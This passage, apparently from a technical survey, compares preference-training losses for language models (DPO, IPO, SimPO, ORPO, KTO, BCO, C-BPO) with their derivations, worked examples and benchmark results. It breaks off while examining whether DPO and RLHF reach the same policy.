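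The first term reaches zero once the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the dispreferred one by $\delta$. The second is an SFT term on an example response $y_s$, with weight $\lambda$. The loss compares plain log-probabilities, so it needs no reference model. The SFT term regularizes the policy instead.

### When everyone prefers the same response

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first posted in October 2023) argues that DPO can stop constraining the policy altogether, and proposes IPO in response.

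1. Preference datasets usually hold only one label, or a few, for each pair. The observed preference is then often 100%, even where people in general would disagree. If 80% of people would choose a response, three independent labellers will all choose it about half the time, and a single labeller always looks unanimous.
2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite difference in reward gives a preference probability of exactly 1, so matching a 100% preference takes an infinite one.
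3. Because the formula for the best policy contains $e^{r/\beta}$, an infinite reward advantage for the preferred response leaves the dispreferred one with a probability of zero.
4. This happens for every positive $\beta$, since dividing infinity by a larger number still gives infinity. The KL penalty therefore stops limiting the policy, whatever its coefficient.

The DPO loss has the same problem. If a pair always carries the same label, $-\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows and never reaches a minimum. A loss of 0.01 requires a margin of about 4.6, which is a gap of 46 between the log-ratios at $\beta = 0.1$ and 9.2 at $\beta = 0.5$. Raising $\beta$ reduces the gap needed for a given loss but does not give the loss a minimum.

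In principle RLHF has the same weakness, because a reward model that fitted the labels perfectly would also need infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the problem in practice because reward models fit the labels imperfectly. Developers regularise them, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this accidental protection.

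Their remedy starts from a general objective called ΨPO. It maximises an increasing function Ψ of the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from the data's source, minus a KL penalty. If Ψ is the log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy is the same as in RLHF and DPO. But log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. IPO uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The loss for one pair is

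$$\Big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the KL coefficient. Apart from a constant factor, this equals $(m-1)^2$ with $\beta = 2\tau$. Other authors write the target as one half, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) does, so the same coefficient can mean different things in different IPO implementations. The names also vary. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Raheja and Pochhi use "ΨPO" for losses applied to the margin, which is the family that Tang and colleagues described.

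Suppose many people label a pair, and the gap between its log-ratios can take any value, independently of other pairs. The next table gives the gap that minimises each loss when both coefficients are 0.1.

| Share who prefer the first response | Best gap, DPO | Best gap, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5 |

Doubling $\tau$ halves every IPO value, so the coefficient keeps its hold even on unanimous pairs.

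*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues, however, that IPO controls the difference between two responses' log-ratios but not how far either response's probability moves from the reference model's. For example, log-ratios of 5 and 0 give the same loss as −20 and −25, although both responses have become far less likely in the second case.

A fixed target can also be too small. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the dispreferred response the higher probability. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target gap is 5. If the reference model's log-probability for the dispreferred response is higher by 8, then under a policy with zero loss it is still higher by 3.

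### Does the problem arise in practice?

Azar and colleagues acknowledge the simplest reply, which is to stop training early. The logistic loss flattens as the margin grows, so plain gradient descent on a single pair whose margin can change freely needs well over a hundred times as many steps to reach a margin of 10 as to reach 5. Optimisers such as AdamW enlarge small gradients, so they may weaken this protection. Early stopping also means that the training schedule, rather than the objective, limits how far the model drifts from the reference model, so $\beta$ no longer has its intended meaning.

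Another approach is to change the labels. Label smoothing treats each label as wrong with a small probability. If that probability is 10%, the best margin for a unanimous pair is 2.2 instead of infinity, and $\beta$ again determines how far the policy should move. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) trains a separate preference model and uses its probabilities in place of the yes-or-no labels. When the model predicts an 80% preference, the best margin is 1.4. This restores something like the protection that Azar and colleagues saw in RLHF's reward model, but it requires training another network. Zhang also claims a tighter theoretical bound on errors on new data than DPO has with ordinary labels.

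A language model's limited capacity may help too. The table above assumes that training can set each pair's gap separately, but a language model has one set of weights for all pairs. If similar pairs have conflicting labels, widening the gap on one tends to narrow it on another. If labellers disagree as often as InstructGPT's did, such conflicts should be common. Limited capacity is less likely to help with a large model that sees the same pairs many times and can memorise individual labels.

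These replies don't refute the mathematics, but they make it an empirical question whether an ordinary training run gets close to the problem. The early evidence came from very small examples. Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed options. Tang and colleagues used a similar example with three options and perfectly consistent labels. The logistic loss kept pushing the best option's probability towards 1, while the hinge and squared losses stopped short. Tang and colleagues add that real preferences are almost never this consistent, and that the logistic loss then behaves reasonably well.

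### Removing the reference model

Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) removes the reference model's terms from DPO and adds an SFT term on the preferred response:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The first term equals the DPO loss when the reference model assigns the same probability to every response, because the reference terms cancel. CPO's developers designed it for machine translation, where even a human translation may not be the best available. They wanted the model to learn from the contrast between a good translation and a merely adequate one. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that CPO raised most automatic quality scores of ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, though many of the gains were under one point.

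Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference model. It divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, written $|y|$, and subtracts a target margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a_\theta(x,y_w) - a_\theta(x,y_l)] - \gamma\big), \qquad a_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

In the DPO example from the previous section, the policy's log-probabilities were −40 for the preferred response and −50 for the dispreferred one, and the loss was 0.47. If the responses have 20 and 50 tokens, their average log-probabilities per token are −2 and −1, so SimPO ranks the dispreferred response higher. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the number inside the logistic function is −3 and the loss is 3.05. Training on this pair would therefore change the policy much more under SimPO than under DPO.

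SimPO's reward is meant to be closer to the likelihood that guides generation, since DPO can score a response highly even when the policy is unlikely to generate it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) says that SimPO's reward ranks responses in the same order as their likelihood at generation time. That holds for likelihood per token, but in the example the total likelihoods have the opposite order, and ordinary sampling follows the total. *MDPO* (2025) gives another reason for averaging, which is to keep the model from drifting towards longer but worse answers.

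The target margin moves the logistic curve to the right, so a pair keeps a strong influence on training until the preferred response leads by more than $\gamma$. The margin does not give the loss a finite minimum, so the argument about unanimous labels also applies to SimPO. SimPO also saves less memory than it may appear to. *SimPO* (2024) notes that DPO can use just as little if developers run the reference model separately, although this was not standard practice at the time.

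### Combining preference training with SFT

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) aims to replace two training stages with one. It starts from a model that has had no SFT and trains it on preferred responses and on preferences at the same time. Let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability per token, computed as the exponential of the average log-probability. The loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

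The first term is SFT on the preferred response, and the second compares the odds of the two responses. *ORPO* (2024) uses odds rather than probabilities for stability. If the per-token probabilities are 0.8 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the dispreferred one, the odds are 4 and 0.67, a ratio of 6, while the ratio of the probabilities is only 2. To raise the probability ratio to 6 by lowering the dispreferred probability, the model would have to cut it from 0.4 to 0.13. Because odds grow faster than probabilities, the model can satisfy the preference term without suppressing the dispreferred response as heavily. This matters more for a model that hasn't yet learned to write in the style of the dataset.

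The table below lists the losses. In it, $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the total log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, $n_w$ and $n_l$ are their token counts, $o_w$ and $o_l$ are their log-odds in ORPO, and $\ell_s$ is the total log-probability of an SFT example.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Shape | Reference model | Length | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | Logistic | Yes | Total | No |
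| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\delta-\ell_w+\ell_l)-\lambda\ell_s$ | Hinge | No | Total | Yes |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | Squared | Yes | Total | No |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\ell_w-\beta\ell_l)-\ell_w$ | Logistic | No | Total | Yes |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\ell_w/n_w-\beta\ell_l/n_l-\gamma)$ | Logistic | No | Average | No |
| ORPO | $-\ell_w/n_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l)$ | Logistic | No | Average | Yes |

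### Comparisons with equal tuning

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats DPO. *SimPO*, for example, claims consistently better results than existing methods. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the same $\beta$ has different effects in different losses. Near a margin of zero, any smooth $f$ is approximately quadratic. The minimum of this quadratic is at a margin of 2 for DPO's logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss. DPO therefore needs about twice the $\beta$ as the squared loss to keep the policy equally close to the reference model.

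Tang and colleagues tested this on summarisation. They trained policies with six different losses and a range of $\beta$ values for 20,000 steps each, saving the policy every 2,000 steps. An 11-billion-parameter preference model judged the summaries. The curves of quality against KL divergence looked alike for all six losses and peaked at about the same height. The squared loss did best at a $\beta$ of about 1, while most of the others peaked nearer 10. Peak performance was also similar in a second test, where a different language model judged 2,000 summaries. The choice of $\beta$ affected performance more than the choice of loss did.

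The most thorough comparison since then is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, published in the 2026 ICML proceedings. The team gave every method the same SFT model and preference pairs, then tuned each one separately. Most searches covered at least six values of $\beta$ and up to four learning rates, and the whole project took about 651 GPU-days. The team removed ORPO's SFT term and added a $\beta$ to give it the same form as the other methods.

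The table gives results for the four pairwise losses. The first three columns of scores are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard both use a language model as judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates adjusted for response length. The mathematics column gives the average accuracy on six tests of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, trained on separate pairs of mathematical solutions.

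| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, mean of best three settings | ArenaHard | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 32.8 |

Before preference training, the Llama model scored 10.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Training with any of the losses raised the score by at least 16 points. The best and worst losses were only 1.4 points apart, and each score had a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO had the best single result but the lowest mean over its three best settings. On a simpler summarisation task, 3-billion-parameter models trained with each of the four losses won between 90% and 92% of comparisons.

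A few gaps were larger, but they didn't all favour the same loss. With Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3 on ArenaHard and IPO scored 15.9, but IPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics, SimPO scored more than a point below DPO at both model sizes tested. SimPO's score in the 8-billion-parameter Llama experiment may be slightly low because it was run with a single learning rate and received less tuning than the other losses.

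The best settings varied much more than the scores. DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.003 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.05 for summarisation and 0.1 for mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. If researchers tune a new loss carefully but leave DPO's $\beta$ at its original default of 0.1, they could easily credit the new loss with an advantage that came from the tuning.

Separating SFT from preference training had a bigger effect than changing the pairwise loss. In a test where both stages used UltraFeedback, ORPO's original one-stage recipe scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2. With SFT first and only the odds-ratio term afterwards, it scored 24.1, compared with 23.4 for DPO. Putting the SFT term back into the second stage lowered ORPO's score to 13.4, though such a term can still help when preferred responses lose probability.

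Losses that used a reference model were generally less likely to degrade the trained model under poor settings, but their best results were no better than those of losses without one. DPO and IPO also did better when SFT had used only 1% to 5% of its data. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test the hinge loss or CPO, so the evidence that the hinge loss performs like the others comes largely from the 2024 summarisation experiments. Both studies used fixed datasets and relied heavily on language models as judges.

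The choice among pairwise losses on fixed data therefore seems to matter little once each is tuned fairly. The 2025 study found a clearer difference between these losses and "pointwise" ones, which train on the same pairs but score each response separately. The simplest pointwise loss, called ASFT, is $-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log(1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x))$, which is binary cross-entropy on each response. When used to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four pointwise losses produced AlpacaEval 2 scores between 20.8 and 23.2, below those from all four pairwise losses. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups had nearly the same scores.

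Gorbatovski and colleagues think the difference comes from the average score a model gives to all responses to a prompt. Adding the same amount to the scores of both responses leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but changes a pointwise loss, so pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to adjust that average. They tested this on tiny networks with an artificial offset for some prompts. Pairwise losses did clearly better with three hidden units, but the advantage disappeared in networks with more than four, which had enough capacity to remove the offset and rank the responses.

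## Learning from single approval and disapproval labels

Gorbatovski and colleagues used pointwise losses to train models on preference pairs, but these losses can also be used when each example has a prompt, a single response and a label recording whether someone approved of the response. The classifier then predicts whether a response is good, instead of which of two is better.

Approval and disapproval labels are easier to collect than comparisons because they need only one response, which the user has usually read already, rather than two responses and someone willing to read both. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from users. Developers can also convert ratings into these labels by choosing a cut-off.

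A single label gives less information than a comparison. In a comparison, the same labeller judges two responses to the same prompt, so a hard question or a strict labeller affects both. A single thumbs-down might mean that the answer was poor, or that no answer would have satisfied the user. A method that learns from single labels therefore needs a reference point, a level of reward that separates good responses from bad ones.

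### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed the best-known method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. With $h_\theta$ again standing for the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if approved}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if disapproved}\end{cases}$$

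The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ apply to desirable and undesirable responses, and $\lambda_y$ is the one that matches the label. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the reference point $z_0$ is 1 and both weights are 1. A desirable response with a log-ratio of 2 has a value of $\sigma(0.1)$, or 0.52, and a loss of 0.48. An undesirable response with a log-ratio of −3 has a value of $\sigma(0.4)$, or 0.60, and a loss of 0.40.

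In theory, the reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. If training raises the probability of approved responses in a crude way that also raises $z_0$, the loss doesn't improve.

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require generating new text, so KTO estimates it from the batch. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. The original pairs would give a worse estimate, because people often chose those responses as especially good or bad examples. The estimate is biased, but it requires only one more pass through the network, and gradients do not flow through it.

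The weights compensate for unequal numbers of approvals and disapprovals. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of approved and disapproved examples. With ten disapprovals for every approval and $\lambda_U$ set to 1, $\lambda_D$ would be between 10 and 15. They suggest giving disapprovals more weight when avoiding bad output matters most, as in preventing toxic text.

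### How much of KTO comes from prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain how people choose between uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, each additional unit matters less than the last, and losses matter more than equal gains. In the 1992 version, the median person values a gain of $z$ dollars at $z^{0.88}$ and a loss of the same size at $-2.25\,z^{0.88}$. A gain of 100 dollars therefore counts as about 58, and a loss of 100 dollars as about −129.

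KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and the flattening on both sides of it. It replaces the power function, which makes training numerically unstable, with the logistic function. Loss aversion mostly disappears, since the default weights are equal and the recommended range favours approvals. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value monetary gambles. They also show that DPO belongs to the same broad family of losses, with the dispreferred response as its reference point. Prospect theory seems to have suggested a useful shape for the loss, but the evidence for it comes from experiments.

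Because of this flattening, KTO gives little weight to examples whose labels strongly contradict the model. Apart from $\beta$ and $\lambda$, each example's gradient has a weight of $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u$ is $\beta(h_\theta - z_0)$. The weight peaks at 0.25 when $u$ is zero and falls to 0.02 when $u$ is 4 or −4. An approved response at −4 is one the model gets badly wrong, and a logistic loss would give it a weight of 0.98 instead of 0.02. The low weight helps if the label is a mistake, but it can cause underfitting if the label is correct and the example is merely difficult. To counter underfitting, the paper recommends a smaller $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

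KTO also treats disagreement differently from a logistic loss. Suppose a share $q$ of people approve of a response. With equal weights, the average loss is

$$q\,(1-\sigma(u)) + (1-q)\,\sigma(u) = q + (1-2q)\,\sigma(u)$$

If $q$ is above one half, this keeps falling as $u$ rises. With the reference point fixed, KTO therefore pushes $u$ up without limit for a response with 60% approval. A logistic loss would stop pushing once $u$ reached the log-odds of approval, about 0.41.

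Ethayarajh and colleagues count this majority rule as a strength. They prove that DPO's optimal policy can make the minority's preferred response more likely than the majority's, if the reference model already makes it likely enough. With a 60% majority and $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model would have to make it about 58 times as likely as the majority's choice. But they compare the end point of DPO with the direction of a KTO update, and DPO also moves towards the majority's choice before the KL penalty stops it. They concede that following the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

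### A bound on the DPO loss

In Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), Jung and colleagues apply binary cross-entropy to the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$, with a label of 1 for approved responses and 0 for disapproved ones. Their main theorem proves that this loss is always higher than the DPO loss on preference pairs.

Take a pair with implicit rewards $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$, and let $a = \hat r_w$ and $b = -\hat r_l$. The margin is then $a+b$. Since $-\log\sigma(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, the cross-entropy of the two responses is $\log(1+e^{-a}) + \log(1+e^{-b})$, which is the logarithm of a product:

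$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-a} + e^{-b} + e^{-(a+b)} \;>\; 1 + e^{-(a+b)}$$

The inequality holds because $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$ are both positive. Taking logarithms of both ends gives

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \log\sigma(-\hat r_l) \;>\; -\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

The right-hand side is the DPO loss, which contains both responses in one logistic function. Each term on the left-hand side contains only one response. The left-hand side's average over a dataset therefore splits into an average over preferred responses and an average over dispreferred ones, which can be computed without knowing which responses were paired.

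### The reward shift

The bound can be loose. If the implicit rewards are 2.4 for the preferred response and 1.6 for the dispreferred one, the margin is 0.8 and the DPO loss is 0.37. Binary cross-entropy on the same pair is 1.87, almost all of it from the dispreferred response, which the classifier classifies as good because its reward is positive.

BCO subtracts a constant $\delta$ from both rewards before classifying them. The constant cancels in the difference between the rewards, so the DPO loss stays the same and the bound still holds.

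| | Loss on preferred response | Loss on dispreferred response | Bound | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.09 | 1.78 | 1.87 | 0.37 |
| Shift of 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.37 |

The best shift $\delta$ is the midpoint of the two rewards. In the expanded product, only $e^{-(\hat r_w-\delta)}$ and $e^{\hat r_l-\delta}$ depend on $\delta$. Their product does not, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. In the example, the sum falls from 5.04 to 1.34. The sum never reaches zero, so a gap always remains.

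With unpaired data there are no midpoints to compute. BCO uses one shift for the whole dataset, halfway between the average reward of approved responses and that of disapproved ones, and smooths it with a moving average during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big], \qquad \delta = \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[\hat r_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_{D^-}[\hat r_\theta]\Big)$$

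Here $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the approved and disapproved examples. A single shift works less well when the general level of rewards varies between prompts. A second pair with rewards of −1.0 and −1.8 also has a DPO loss of 0.37, but its best shift is −1.4. The shared shift is 0.3, which gives a bound of 1.66 on each pair. Gorbatovski and colleagues blamed this prompt-level offset for the weaker results of pointwise losses.

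### What the theorem leaves open

A loss that stays above the DPO loss doesn't necessarily have its minimum in the same place. If training drives the cross-entropy close to zero, the DPO loss must be close to zero too, but the cross-entropy can't get that low when people disagree.

Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and each comparison becomes an approval of the winner and a disapproval of the loser. If training can set the two rewards freely, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 4$, or 1.39. Binary cross-entropy is lowest when each shifted reward equals the log-odds of approval, which is 1.39 for A and −1.39 for B, so the margin is 2.77. At $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between the log-ratios is 27.7 for BCO and 13.9 for DPO. The DPO loss at BCO's margin is 0.62, compared with its minimum of 0.50. Both methods rank A above B, but they lead to different policies at the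 same $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ for BCO would remove the difference in this example.

The theorem also assumes that the approved and disapproved responses come from pairs. Real users might approve of responses A and B 90% of the time each but mostly prefer A, and their approvals wouldn't show that preference. Jung and colleagues caution that minimising the bound may not minimise the DPO loss.

### Approvals and disapprovals from different tasks

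Preference pairs balance good and bad examples on every prompt, but user feedback doesn't. Suppose 80% of approvals are for writing answers and 20% are for coding answers, and the proportions are reversed for disapprovals. A model can then reduce its loss by making typical writing answers more probable and typical coding answers less probable, without learning what makes either kind of answer good.

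The first version of the BCO paper, from April 2024, included a remedy that does not appear in the 2025 revision. It weights each disapproved example by a density ratio, the frequency of its prompt among approvals divided by its frequency among disapprovals:

$$w(x) = \frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)} = \frac{P(\text{approved}\mid x)}{P(\text{disapproved}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{disapproved})}{P(\text{approved})}$$

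In the example, disapproved writing answers get a weight of 4 and disapproved coding answers a weight of 0.25. After weighting, writing accounts for 80% of the disapprovals, the same share as among the approvals. Individual prompts rarely repeat, so their frequencies can't be counted. Instead, a separate classifier can predict the label from the prompt alone, and the second form, which follows from Bayes' rule, turns its predictions into an estimate of the ratio. The correction can't help if nobody disapproved of any writing answer, because there is nothing to reweight. If there are only a few disapproved writing answers, their large weights make the training noisy.

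### Do single labels work as well as pairs?

An early experiment suggested that models might learn well from single approval and disapproval labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with a version of PPO that used fixed data and replaced the reward model with scores of +1 and −1. It matched DPO on every model they tried except the largest, the 30-billion-parameter Llama, though it was sensitive to its settings.

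They then tested KTO by splitting each preference pair into an approved and a disapproved example. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO did significantly better than DPO on the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the smaller Pythia models. KTO still outperformed DPO on Llama 7B after they discarded 90% of the approved responses.

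Another test used only one response per prompt, which removed all pairing and 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the answers of a Mistral 7B model trained with KTO on this reduced data to the dataset's answers in 63% of cases, compared with 60% for DPO on the full pairs and 65% for KTO on all responses. Human judges, who made 214 comparisons for each method, preferred KTO on all responses to the dataset's answers in 73% of cases and DPO in 62%.

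Later evidence, from tests of BCO, is less favourable to KTO. The first version of the paper used StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral 7B, with GPT-4 as judge. BCO performed about as well as DPO and KTO on paired data, and the model also improved when trained on simulated feedback in which approvals and disapprovals came from different prompts. The 2025 revision used four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as judge. On two preference datasets, plain binary cross-entropy did better than SFT but worse than DPO. With the reward shift added, it did about as well as DPO, while KTO did worse than DPO in most settings.

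Jung and colleagues also tested BCO on HelpSteer2, a dataset with helpfulness scores, counting a score of 4 as approval and anything lower as disapproval. BCO beat DPO on all four models. The binary labels may have helped by preserving information that the pairs lost. If one response scores 3 and another scores 2, DPO treats the first as preferred, but under the binary labels both count as disapproved. The next table gives general benchmark results for two models that had already been instruction-tuned.

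| Training on HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, ArenaHard | Qwen 2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B, ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

The ArenaHard scores are uncertain by about two points in either direction, so BCO's lead there is only weak evidence that it works better. On AlpacaEval 2, all three methods slightly lowered the Qwen model's score.

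Jung and colleagues attribute KTO's weaker results to its reference point. In their runs, the reference point fell to zero early and stayed there because KTO doesn't allow it to go negative, and the policy remained close to the reference model. The training settings could also explain the results. Jung and colleagues trained every method on the two preference datasets at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend $5\times10^{-6}$ for KTO and say it usually needs two to ten times DPO's rate. On HelpSteer2, where 39% of the labels were approvals, Jung and colleagues report a weight of 1.58 on disapprovals. Unless this is a misprint, the weighted ratio of approvals to disapprovals was about 0.4, far below the recommended range of 1 to 1.5.

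The two papers also differ on the shape of the loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's flattening curve with a logistic loss, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. That version kept KTO's reference point, so it wasn't BCO, and the two methods weren't tuned equally in either paper. KTO remains in use, for example in *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

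The main experiments all derived their labels from comparisons or ratings, often made by paid annotators or other language models, rather than collecting approvals and disapprovals from real users. Jung and colleagues call the lack of a benchmark with real binary feedback their main limitation. Users' clicks may be noisier than the derived labels, and people who click may differ from those who don't.

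### Personalisation and shared preferences

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses binary labels to learn one person's style from unpaired text. It treats the user's past writing as approved and other users' writing as disapproved. Nobody actually gave these disapprovals, and much of the other users' writing is acceptable to the user because it has qualities they share, such as short headlines. Ordinary KTO or BCO would train the model away from these shared qualities along with the real differences.

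Their method, C-BPO, borrows a correction from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains classifiers on known positive examples and a mixture of unknown ones. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of other users' writing resembles the target user's. The average loss from labelling all of it as disapproved, $N_{\text{others}}$, is then a mixture of the loss on the similar part and the loss on the rest. The user's own writing, labelled as disapproved, provides an estimate $N_{\text{own}}$ for the similar part. Subtracting it leaves the loss on the rest:

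$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C-BPO}} = P_{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\big(0,\; N_{\text{others}} - \alpha N_{\text{own}}\big)$$

$P_{\text{own}}$ is the usual loss on the user's writing, labelled as approved. If $N_{\text{others}}$ is 0.9, $N_{\text{own}}$ is 1.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the corrected loss on the rest is $(0.9 - 0.4 \times 1.2)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.7$. Taking the maximum with zero stops a flexible model from driving the estimate below zero by overfitting.

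C-BPO also keeps separate moving averages of the rewards for the two groups and sets $\delta$ halfway between them. Ma and colleagues say that BCO averages the groups together, which shifts the reference point toward the larger group's average. But BCO's published formula gives the groups equal weight, so this problem would arise only in implementations that pool them.

The table gives ROUGE-L scores from tests of C-BPO on five writing tasks with Mistral 7B. ROUGE-L measures how closely the generated text matches the words and word order of what the user actually wrote. The SFT baseline trains only on the user's history, and CoPE is a DPO-based method that generates its own negative examples.

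| Task | SFT | KTO | BCO | CoPE | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.218 | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.239 | 0.269 |
| Reviews | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.146 | 0.154 |
| Topic writing | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| News headlines | 0.182 | 0.173 | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.198 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.454 | 0.431 | 0.443 | 0.461 | 0.481 |

KTO beat SFT only on abstracts, which fits the idea that KTO penalises shared qualities. C-BPO did best on every task except topic writing. When the researchers deliberately chose other users whose writing resembled the target user's, KTO and BCO performed worse, and C-BPO needed a larger $\alpha$.

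The correction is less exact than it is in theory, because positive-unlabelled learning assumes that some of the unlabelled examples come from the same source as the positive ones, but here they all come from other people. Ma and colleagues therefore treat $\alpha$ as an adjustable coefficient and estimate it from the similarity between users' histories. The method also needs access to other users' raw writing, so it can't be used where personal data must stay on each user's device.

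## Whether DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

The case for replacing reinforcement learning with classification depends largely on the claim that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy. The derivation of DPO proves this for an idealised problem. Real training differs from that problem in several ways, some of which hurt DPO more than RLHF, while others hurt both or favour DPO.

### The claim and its premises

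Suppose both methods use the same reference model and the same $\beta$, and let $r^*$ be the reward behind people's preferences. The claim is that the policy that minimises the DPO loss also maximises the KL-penalised objective for $r^*$. RLHF would find this policy with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser. The claim has five premises:

1. A single scalar reward explains people's preferences through the Bradley-Terry model.
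2. The language model can represent the optimal policy.
3. The preference pairs cover the responses that matter.
4. Training fully minimises the loss.
5. There are enough labels to reveal the true preference probabilities.

Under these premises, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first response in a pair, the average DPO loss is lowest at the margin $m$ where $\sigma(m) = p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p$ is the logistic function of the difference in true rewards, so the margin must equal that difference. If this holds for enough pairs to link all the responses to a prompt, the implicit reward and $r^*$ differ only by a constant for that prompt, which does not change the optimal policy.

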